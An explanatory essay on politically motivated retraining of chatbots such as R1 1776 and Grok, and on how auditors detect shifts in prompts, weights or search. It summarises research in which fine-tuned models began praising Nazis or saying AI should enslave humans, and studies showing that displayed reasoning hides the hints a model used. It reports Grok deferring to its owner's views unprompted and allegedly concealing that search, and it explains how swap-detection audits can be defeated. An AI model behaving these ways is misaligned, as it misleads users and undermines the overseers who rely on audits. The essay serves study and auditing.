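In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, for an openly political reason. The original model avoided or sanitised answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity named the retrained model R1 1776 and published its weights.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces Perplexity's account of the method. Human experts listed about 300 censored topics. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise them in several languages and used it to search users' questions, keeping only those users had permitted it to use. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that this produced 40,000 prompts. Perplexity said the hardest part was finding accurate and well-reasoned answers to train on,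 and it did not disclose exactly where those answers came from.

Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and AI judges to estimate how often it dodged questions. The company's *R1 1776* describes the model as unbiased and says its mathematics and reasoning are on par with the original's. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares the two models on four benchmarks, including a mathematics contest and a broad test of knowledge.

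Perplexity specified its project much better than Musk did his. It named its starting model, the fault it wanted to remove and a test for whether the fault was gone, and anyone with enough computing power can run both versions side by side. But passing a test for evasion does not show that the new answers are right. A model could pass by repeating an American government's view of Taiwan, just as DeepSeek-R1 had repeated China's.

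Perplexity's task was also easier in one respect, because DeepSeek-R1's pretraining data probably covered the censored subjects and retraining only had to get the model to include that information in its answers. But an owner who dislikes Grok's answer on political violence wants the model to give a different conclusion from the same evidence.

### Why it is hard to do well

In July 2025, while Grok's behaviour was in the news, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces, that people had no idea how hard it was to make a model trained on human feedback even "centrist", let alone reactionary. Roon added that a prompt can impose a political line, but the model then becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", because an instruction does not remove its ingrained style, taboos and worldview.

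According to Roon, the assistant's manner fits most naturally with authoritative internet writing, such as Wikipedia and news articles, which Roon called left-liberal. Good fine-tuning data can separate that manner from the politics. Roon's base case was that this would take "thousands of examples of tasteful responses to touchy questions", though newer techniques might need fewer.

Roon works for a competitor and gave no data for this opinion. Rozado's $300 model, RightWingGPT, had an easier task, which may explain why it seems to conflict with Roon's view. It only had to score right of centre on questionnaires and seem conservative to a few selected testers. A commercial chatbot has to discuss abortion with people on both sides, keep its facts straight and avoid bringing politics into unrelated questions, such as those about gardening. A few examples are enough for a crude shift, and most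 of Roon's thousands of examples would go towards teaching the model where the shift should stop.

Political positions are also linked inside models, so it is hard to change one alone. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned four models on six political topics. Training on one topic changed stances on others, which the researchers traced to a set of neurons that respond to politics in general. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues, based on one model, that alignment training makes answers look neutral but leaves partisan associations intact inside the model. In the pretrained version of that model, an internal feature for progressive advocacy was active on questions about abortion, but also on ones about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

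### Answers that move without being trained

The GPT-4.1 models that learned right-leaning economics also became more right-leaning on medicine and moral reasoning, and shifted slightly to the right on holiday plans and food. On questions such as which way to go at a fork in the road, the right-leaning version chose right, clockwise or starboard 54% of the time, the original 47% and the left-leaning version 42%. Graham and colleagues think the directional effect may be a shallow association between words, but it would still be a fault in a navigation app.

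Some answers shifted in directions nobody intended. Training on deliberately balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. A model trained to prefer classical music, in the voice of a snobbish professor, moved right on several subjects but left on the environment. Training on just 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, on matters such as hiring and performance reviews, produced nine tenths of the leftward shift caused by the left-leaning economics data. A company building a workplace assistant could cause a similar political shift by accident.

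The same models gave more extreme answers to leading questions. On 85 questions designed to draw out hard-right views, the right-leaning economics model's average extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a second set designed to draw out hard-left views, it rose from 0.11 to 0.31. So the training did more than shift the model's politics to the right. It may also have made the model more likely to go along with whatever a question suggested.

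Prompting had narrower effects than fine-tuning. When the researchers put five of the training examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1, its economics answers shifted most of the way towards the fine-tuned model's. On other subjects, right-leaning examples in the prompt changed little. This is a reason for an owner who is unhappy with a single answer to edit the prompt, even if the model remains as inconsistent as Roon warned.

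### Emergent misalignment

The most serious side effect first appeared in models trained to write insecure code. In work first released in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws, without comment on the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give shocking answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or praising Nazi ideology. Such answers made up 20% of its replies to a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

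Two control experiments suggest why this happens. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers infer that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers it is trained on, as well as their content. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways, and the model starts to write like such a person.

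Later work supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on bad advice in many fields, including car maintenance, produced the same effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that was shared across four kinds of harmful training and present before any fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to an untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%.

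Andreas Schou, an AI researcher whom Cooper interviewed, applies the idea to Grok. He argues that chatbots learn to be helpful, kind and truthful together, so training one to be "anti-woke" would also activate the language of cruelty and Nazism. Others suspected something similar behind the posts of 8 July 2025. The economics experiments support part of this argument, since training on measured conservative answers led to racial pseudoscience under leading questions. But training on left-leaning answers led to a defence of political violence, so the risk is not limited to right-wing training. Cooper also reports that fine-tuning cannot remove these associations. It can at least keep them from showing, since 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misaligned answers in GPT-4o.

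The follow-up most relevant to the violence question is *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, none of them harmful in itself. The less plausible the answers were to the model before training, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on mild errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The model wrote wrong answers in conversation but still gave the correct ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests.

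They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events. For each event, one dataset came from a model told simply to assert the false version, and another came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the false version was true. Fine-tuning on the second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the fine-tuned model came closer to representing the false fact as true.

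If an owner trains a chatbot to answer that the left has been more violent and changes nothing else, the result is close to the first case, because the new answer contradicts the death tolls the model has learned. Surrounding the claim with a consistent alternative history could reduce the conflict. That would be a more thorough deception with fewer visible side effects. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test training on invented documents like those Slocum and colleagues used.

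Screening the training data would have given little warning. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. Graham and colleagues' slanted data also passed OpenAI's moderation check.

### Losses in accuracy

Fine-tuning can make a model less reliable without making it worse at schoolwork. All but one of Graham and colleagues' models scored within one percentage point of the original on a set of mathematical word problems. The exception, which had learned false claims about food safety, lost 16 points.

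They also tested how firmly each model corrected users who described dangerous delusions, such as a diabetic who had stopped taking insulin. GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 out of 1. A model trained on marketing copy for food supplements scored 0.59, although every claim in the copy had some research behind it. The model that had learned false claims about food safety scored 0.10. A company that checks only mathematics and coding before a release would have caught the problem with the food safety model but missed the one with the supplement model.

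### From research models to a commercial chatbot

Much of this evidence comes from models far smaller than Grok. PoliTune used models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and the model trained towards the citizens' assembly had 8 billion. Results from small models probably understate the side effects. When Graham and colleagues repeated their economics training on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, it moved 4 points to the right or 9 to the left, much less than GPT-4.1 did. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but rates of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. Both are commercial models, so the effect is not limited to research models, though both are now old.

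The experiments also differ from commercial practice in their training data, which probably exaggerates the effects. Researchers usually train on only one kind of example, while a company mixes political examples with much other material. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift on other subjects, and the right-leaning model still differed significantly from the original in only 2 of 10 categories. A larger share of ordinary data might reduce the side effects further, but it could also weaken the intended change.

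*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose pretraining included many examples of well-behaved AI still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice. If that holds for larger models, rewriting the training text as Musk proposed would not protect Grok from badly chosen fine-tuning examples.

The percentages should be read with caution. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates of misalignment depend on the judge and on the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, and a model that has only become less competent can look malicious. Graham and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models that do not reason before answering. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a current version of Grok, which relies heavily on reward-based training.

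R1 1776, which has 671 billion weights, is the only case here of a company retraining a commercial-size model for a stated political purpose. Perplexity tested the model's evasion, mathematics and reasoning, but not whether its opinions had shifted on subjects outside the list of censored topics.

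## Detecting whether the weights have changed

Anyone can test what Perplexity's retraining did, because the weights of both versions are public. Outsiders can examine only the answers of current Grok versions, and those can change without retraining. xAI may have edited the prompt, Grok may have found different web pages, or the model may have worded its reply differently the second time. An auditor has to rule these out before concluding that the weights have changed.

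### The audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor suspects that a new version of Grok blames the left for political violence more readily than the old one did.

1. Before the old version disappears, save its answers in full, along with the exact model name, the settings and the published prompt. Note which product the prompt belongs to and its date.
2. Put the same questions to both versions through the API, without the published prompt. Compare the number of tokens sent with the number the API counts as input. A large gap means that the company has added text of its own.
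3. Switch off web search, X search and any memory of earlier conversations.
4. Ask each question many times, starting a new conversation each time. Collect two separate batches from the old version, to see how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.
5. Have the same people or models score all the answers, without telling them which version wrote which.
6. Compare the versions, then turn the prompt and the search back on one at a time and compare them again.

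| Result | Where the shift probably lies |
|---|---|
| The versions agree without the prompt and differ when each has its own | The prompt |
| They agree without search and differ with it | The search results, or the way each version searches |
| They differ with prompt, search and memory all off, by more than the old version's two batches differ | The weights, unless the company has added hidden instructions or changed its serving software |

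Princeton researchers used a baseline like the one in step 4 for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Shortly before the 2026 midterms, they had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. On a seven-point scale, answers with and without memory differed by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory did. On average, memory moved the answers towards the user's party. These results are preliminary and the effect is small. The researchers needed the second memory-off answer to separate the effect from ordinary variation.

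Scoring can also make an unchanged model appear to have shifted. Timoneda asked Grok 4.3 whether people should have free access to guns, and under pressure it sometimes replied with a bare "Yes". One of his two judges, GPT-5.5, scored that reply 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the other, Claude Opus 4.8, scored it 5. Grok's answers on guns clearly followed the user's views on abortion when GPT-5.5 was the only judge, but the link was not statistically significant when Claude was the only judge. An auditor who switched judges between versions could easily mistake the effect of the new judge for a change in Grok.

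### How the New York Times traced a shift to the prompt

The New York Times analysis of September 2025 is the best example of such an audit for Grok, though it tested prompts rather than weights. Reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 questions under xAI's successive prompts. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that the reporters analysed thousands of responses.

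By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly those on government and the economy. Roughly one third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes a marked jump to the left just after the antisemitic posts of early July, and says xAI reversed that jump within days. Single answers could change completely in that time. Under the 8 July prompt, Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and under the 11 July prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

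The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without its editorial instructions. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This design works because changing the prompt does not change the weights. If the reporters run the same model under the May prompt and then the July prompt, any difference beyond chance must come from the prompt. The business version supports the same conclusion, since removing the instructions also removed much of the slant.

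The replay shows that the prompts were enough to move Grok's answers, but not that they were the only thing that changed for users. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, midway through the period, so people on X may have received new weights as well as new instructions. A replay on one model would miss any shift that came with the new weights.

The May prompt fits on a page, and anyone can keep a copy and replay it, but the weights of an unpublished model stay on xAI's servers. Once xAI withdraws a version from the API, an auditor can only reread the answers that someone saved, and can no longer ask the violence question if it wasn't among them. The saved questions should therefore cover far more subjects than the current dispute.

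### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose the old Grok gives a right-leaning answer 50% of the time and the new one 60%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that shift and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If all the answers are independent, the number needed from each version is:

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

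- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, here 0.5 and 0.6.
- $z_{0.975}=1.96$ comes from the normal distribution and sets the 5% risk of a false alarm, split between the two directions.
- $z_{0.80}=0.84$ comes from the same distribution and sets the 80% chance of detection.

The squared sum is 7.85, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives about 385 answers per version.

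With 41 answers per version, the auditor could reliably detect only a gap of about 31 points, assuming the greatest possible variation in the answers. If the chatbot started at exactly 50%, the detectable gap would be 28 points, so the auditor could miss a change from even-handed to leaning right in three out of four answers.

Asking each of the 41 questions ten times gives 410 answers per version, which is enough to detect a ten-point shift on those particular questions. These answers are much weaker evidence about political questions in general, because ten answers about abortion resemble each other and reveal little about the chatbot's answers on taxes. If $m$ is the number of repeats per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question, $N$ answers are equivalent to only $N/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 410 answers are equivalent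 to about 75 independent ones, and even a thousand repeats per question would not raise that number above 82.

Timoneda's data show this effect. The link between users' views on abortion and Grok's answers to a question about guns had a p-value of 0.001 when he treated every answer as independent, but 0.022 when he allowed for the similarity of answers within a conversation.

Asking both versions the same questions helps more than repetition alone, because the auditor can subtract one version's result from the other's on each question. This cancels out differences between easy and divisive questions. Suppose each version answers every question once, and 15% of the answers switch from left to right while 5% switch from right to left. The net shift is again ten points, but the auditor would need only about 155 shared questions to detect it, instead of 385 separate ones. If the two versions'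 answers were unrelated, so that half of them switched, pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

| Design | Answers per version | Smallest shift it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 41 independent answers | 41 | 31 points |
| 41 questions asked ten times, not paired, with a correlation of 0.5 | 410 | 23 points |
| 41 questions asked ten times and paired, where the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points | 410 | 11 points |
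| 385 independent answers | 385 | 10 points |

The correlation and the standard deviation in the table are assumptions. An auditor can estimate both from a small trial before running the full test.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the Times result about Grok's politics as a whole. Suppose 22 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, which fits "more than half" and "about a third". If each move were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. So the evidence that xAI's prompts changed the answers to these questions is strong, because it comes from thousands of responses, but the evidence for a general move to the right is weaker. The split by subject is probably the more useful finding.

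An auditor who tests all 41 questions separately at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms. Choosing the largest change afterwards and presenting it as the result would be misleading.

### What the comparison of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 can show

Timoneda compared two versions of Grok by running the same scripted conversations about abortion with each, 250 with Grok 3 in February 2026 and 250 with Grok 4.3 in July. Nobody could query Grok 3 by the time he published, so the comparison was possible only because he had saved its answers. Each group of 50 scripted users held a different view and asked for Grok's position three times. In the table, 0 means that abortion should always be illegal and 10 that it should always be legal. The averages leave out refusals.

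| User's politics | Grok 3: answers that took a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: answers that took a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 34 of 150 | 9.24 | 44 of 150 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 of 150 | 5.05 | 22 of 150 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 of 150 | None | 10 of 150 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 of 150 | 1.90 | 50 of 150 | 3.58 |
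| Strongly conservative | 2 of 150 | 0.00 | 24 of 150 | 0.83 |

The change for strongly liberal users is convincing. Grok 3 agreed with them almost completely when it answered, while Grok 4.3 gave them slightly restrictive answers. Counting each conversation only once still leaves at least 28 conversations for Grok 3 and 17 for Grok 4.3, and a drop of almost five points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

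Grok 4.3 takes a position with strongly conservative users more often than Grok 3 did. After the second request for a direct answer, Grok 3 took a position in 2 of 50 conversations and Grok 4.3 in 16 of 50, a rise of 28 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14. Grok 3's two answers are too few to tell whether Grok 4.3 agrees with these users more or less than before.

The results for other groups don't fit a simple move to the right. Moderate liberals received the same average answer from both versions, and moderate conservatives received a less restrictive one from Grok 4.3. So the finding that the newer version no longer accommodates liberals depends mainly on the strongly liberal group. A test that ignored the user's politics and scored refusals as neutral would have detected very little change, since the overall averages are 5.10 and 4.72.

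The two versions have different weights, and those are the most likely source of the difference in behaviour. But five months passed between the two sets of conversations, and xAI could have changed any hidden instructions on its API in that time. Timoneda also used a single judge for this comparison, which he had not registered in advance. His data show that Grok's behaviour changed, and he states that outsiders cannot observe why.

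### A lean that disappears without web search

Another test, from October 2026, shows how badly an audit can go wrong if it leaves search on. The organisation Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, used the APIs to ask two models which candidate to choose in nearly 500 races in the coming midterm elections, and required a single name in each answer. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed on fewer than one race in ten.

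Four months earlier, the Washington Post had found that Grok 4.3 gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The researchers' smaller test of 30 races without web search makes it unsafe to conclude from comparing the two results that xAI retrained Grok over the summer to favour Republicans.

| Choice without web search | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 3 | 24 |
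| Republican | 0 | 1 |
| Refused | 27 | 5 |

Parikh concludes that GPT's weights already largely determine its decision, while Grok's decision depends on how it searches and what it finds. With search on, Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39%, and the site of the conservative campaign group Turning Point Action in 23%. It also cited non-partisan sources such as Ballotpedia.

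The result for GPT is fairly clear, because its preference persisted without any web pages. Grok's is harder to interpret, because three answers cannot establish a lean towards Democrats and 27 refusals may only mean that Grok knew too little about the candidates. The weights could also affect Grok's answers when it searches, since training can shape which search terms it writes and which results it relies on. Grok searched more often for immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT looked for health care and abortion. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the pages, an auditor could save one set of web pages and give it to several versions with search switched off. If the versions still chose different candidates, the pages could not be the reason.

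A source can also shift a model's answers in the opposite direction from what an auditor expects. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models which party an invented Japanese voter should support, collecting 36,300 answers in their main study. They included a version of Grok that could search only the web. Adding X search made the recommendations more left-leaning, according to Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). An auditor who assumed from American politics that X pulls Grok to the right would have corrected in the wrong direction.

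Begeek reports that a request to Grok's API contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is roughly 900 words, enough for detailed political instructions, though the text could equally be about tools or formatting. Until xAI discloses it, auditors can't assume that a query sent without the published prompt has no prompt at all, or that Grok's answers reflect the weights alone, even without search.

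OpenAI objected that forcing a model to name one candidate does not reflect normal use, and both companies' consumer apps did refuse to choose at first. Parikh says he got similar recommendations from the apps with simple rewording. The objection is fair about what most users see, but a forced choice can still reveal a preference that a refusal hides.

### Tests for a silently swapped model

Statistical tests that don't mention politics can detect whether a company has replaced a model under the same name more efficiently than political questions can.

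Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected short continuations of Wikipedia passages from two sources and compared them character by character or token by token. If both samples come from the same model, continuations from different samples should be about as alike as continuations within one sample. The auditor can estimate how large a difference chance can produce by pooling the samples, splitting them at random many times and measuring the difference each time. With ten continuations per passage, the method detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77%.

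The test also detected fine-tuning on a subject that its prompts did not cover. The researchers trained a model on computer code, then had it continue passages of Wikipedia text. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. An auditor could therefore detect political retraining without asking political questions.

Some APIs offer richer information, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each likely next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record these values for the first token of the reply. They average the values for each of $K$ possible tokens in an earlier and a later batch, and compute:

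$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two batches. If two tokens average −0.5 and −1.5 in the first batch and −0.7 and −1.1 in the second, the differences are 0.2 and 0.4, and $S$ is 0.3. Recomputing $S$ on random splits of the pooled data again shows whether the observed value is larger than chance would produce. In laboratory tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices.

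The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 probable changes. Fourteen of the endpoints belonged to xAI, and one of these, for Grok 4, changed between July and October. The method cannot show whether xAI altered the weights, an instruction or its servers. xAI had not replied to the researchers' questions about earlier suspected changes. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes.

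Where a company withholds log probabilities, an auditor can look for inputs for which two first words are about equally likely. Suppose Grok begins its reply to some meaningless input with "The" half the time and "I" the other half. After even slight retraining, it will usually begin with the same word almost every time. If the auditor submits the input three times, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same first word each time. With five such inputs, the chance of this happening for all of them is about one in a thousand.

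Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days using five inputs and three replies to each. They found lasting changes on eight endpoints. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

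These tests resemble a smoke alarm. They show that something has changed, and the auditor then has to run the political questions to learn whether it matters. They can also fail in several ways:

- A new system prompt sets them off just as new weights do.
- New serving software can change the output while the weights stay the same, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. Its own test allows for such differences, but it needs a copy of the model that the company claims to be serving.
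- A company can send only some requests to the substitute model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), this kind of mixing reduced the power of the Wikipedia-style test to about 5%, no better than its rate of false alarms.
- The cheap kind of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, is harder to detect than full fine-tuning.

### Comparing two checkpoints directly

When both sets of weights are public, the auditor needs none of these indirect tests. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows at once whether two files are identical. If they differ and one model descends from the other, as R1 1776 does from DeepSeek-R1, the auditor can subtract the old weights from the new. The usual summary is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

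$$\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_j(\theta_{1,j}-\theta_{0,j})^2}$$

In this formula, $\theta_{0,j}$ and $\theta_{1,j}$ are the old and new values of weight $j$.

This number proves that the weights changed, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's politics changed. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, 256 steps of a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute moved the weights by $1.4\times10^{-5}$, about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning ($1.3\times10^{-5}$). Saving the weights in a less precise number format would also change them, even if nobody had tried to change the model's opinions.

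The better test is to run both checkpoints on the same computer with the same prompt and no search. The auditor can then read off the probability each checkpoint assigns to "left" after the violence question, instead of estimating it from hundreds of replies. If the probability is 0.1 in the old checkpoint and 0.6 in the new one, the weights are responsible, because everything else is identical.

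xAI has published weights only for older models, so this method cannot yet settle anything about current versions of Grok. Published weights are also no guarantee of what a service runs. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, and 11 gave measurably different output from the weights Meta had released.

### When a prompt is the harder change to detect

A company can hide a political change better in the weights than in a published prompt, since anyone can read the prompt edit and replay it. People usually assume this holds for all prompts, but an unpublished one can be much harder to find.

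An operator can apply a hidden instruction to only some users, or for only an afternoon. An auditor who queries the API would never encounter an instruction that exists only on X. Grok already has different prompts for different characters. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that the chatbot's website exposed several of them, including one that told a persona to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt line that did not appear in its published prompt history.

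A change in the weights is present wherever the model is used. If xAI trained Grok to say that the left is more violent, the new tendency would appear in the app, on X and in every product developers build on that version, though a local prompt could mask it. Thousands of people could test for it independently and repeat the test for as long as the version remained available. One of the cheap tests for model swaps would probably detect even a full retraining that left the political answers unchanged.

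The advantage disappears if the company serves different weights to different customers, or if the trained behaviour depends on who is asking. Grok 4.3 refused to take a position on abortion in 98% of its answers to users who had said nothing about themselves, so an audit that used only anonymous questions would have missed how differently it treats liberals and conservatives. Auditors should repeat the questions with users of different political views, and save those conversations before the next version replaces the model.

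## Finding the cause of a political shift

An auditor can show that Grok's answers shifted without knowing which change caused the shift or whether anyone at xAI intended it. Experiments can often identify the cause, but no experiment on the model can reveal what people at the company knew or intended.

When a prompt edit causes a political shift, the edit can reveal much about its purpose and who made it. The instruction about Musk and Trump that users found in February 2025 was a plain sentence with an obvious purpose. Someone at xAI had added it, and the company could find out who. According to Fortune, Babuschkin said that Musk "was not involved at any point", but outsiders had to take that claim on trust.

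A political lean in a model's weights can't be traced to a single sentence. News articles in the training corpus, a few hundred fine-tuning examples and the raters' guidelines could all have contributed, in which case removing any one of them might change very little.

### The posts of 8 July 2025

On 8 July 2025 a troll account on X, using the name Cindy Steinberg, called the children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in left-wing activism. Czopek reports that when a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Grok also accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths and tagged an X account as hers, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

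xAI published its explanation four days later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated an "upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model does. The update brought back a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) gives the company's wording that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

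xAI said it had found the harmful lines through ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The old instructions had also told Grok to be "maximally based", slang popular on the far right, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

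The times fit, since sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m. in New York, about when Czopek says Grok started to disown its earlier posts. In reports collected by thezvi, only the bot that replies on X gave the extreme answers, while the private chatbot behaved normally. That also favours xAI's account, because new weights should have affected both products if both ran on the same weights, though outsiders could not check whether they did.

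But the update cannot explain what Grok posted beforehand. Over the holiday weekend, Grok had told a user that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and influence their films with progressive ideas. When it called electing more Democrats "detrimental", another user pointed out that the published prompts had not changed. Something else was already affecting its answers, perhaps an unpublished prompt or a different choice of sources.

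| Suspected cause | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained | Test that would have helped to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published permission to be politically incorrect | Why Grok got worse soon after the prompt edit | Why Grok 4 had the same permission without a similar outbreak | Run the same model with and without the line |
| Retrieval | Answers that rested on a single partisan source | Why Grok adopted the views it found | Give the model the same saved pages under the old and new prompts |
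| Fine-tuning | Offensive answers on many subjects | Why the private chatbot behaved normally | Run the old and new weights with the same prompt |
| Old instructions added upstream | The sudden start and end, and the difference between the two products | The posts of the previous weekend | Rerun the same X threads with and without the three lines |

thezvi's doubts about the prompt rested on his confidence that the same line would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He is probably right about those models, but that doesn't rule out the prompt as a cause. If Grok stops praising Hitler when xAI removes a line, the line was a cause. If another model stays calm with the same line in its prompt, then Grok's weights were a cause too.

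xAI's tests could not support everything it said. Ablating the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can show that certain lines mattered but not that the weights played no part. Musk had blamed an over-compliant model three days earlier. On 8 July, the Grok account had posted that X's users helped xAI to "update the model where training could be improved", which also suggested that the weights were involved.

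The old instructions are still the most likely trigger for the worst posts. To confirm this, outsiders would have needed the full text the model received before each reply, the version of the weights that produced the reply, and the search results the model used. Even a screenshot of the whole conversation isn't enough because a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, as thezvi warns.

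Someone at xAI once wrote those instructions and presumably meant them, but the company says their return was an accident, and it is hard to believe that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler. Musk did want Grok to move right, and repeatedly said so, but his motive is poor evidence of which change produced a particular answer.

### An owner's influence without an instruction

Grok 4 appeared the day after those posts, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions. Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked the chatbot whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

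Willison then looked for an instruction to do this and found none. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which included an instruction to search for sources representing all parties. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran ordinary searches and presented both sides in a table.

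The behaviour also varied between users. One user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". The Decoder reports that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked about immigration and abortion, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

xAI's explanation of 15 July, that the model had inferred it should align itself with its maker, matched Willison's guess. Each part of that inference can come from an innocent source. The prompt tells Grok who built it, news articles in the corpus identify the owner, and post-training may teach a model to speak for its maker. Together they gave Musk an influence over political answers that no one had to write down.

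Techdirt went beyond the evidence in calling the behaviour "deliberate deception". It relied partly on the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had seen Grok try to hide the search. But Willison could read the search in the reasoning that Grok displayed, and a model can leave something out of its answer without anyone at the company asking it to. xAI's innocent explanation isn't proven either, because outsiders would have seen the same searches if its raters had rewarded answers that agreed with Musk.

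A chatbot's displayed reasoning can't establish what caused a political shift in its answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a model had used one. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

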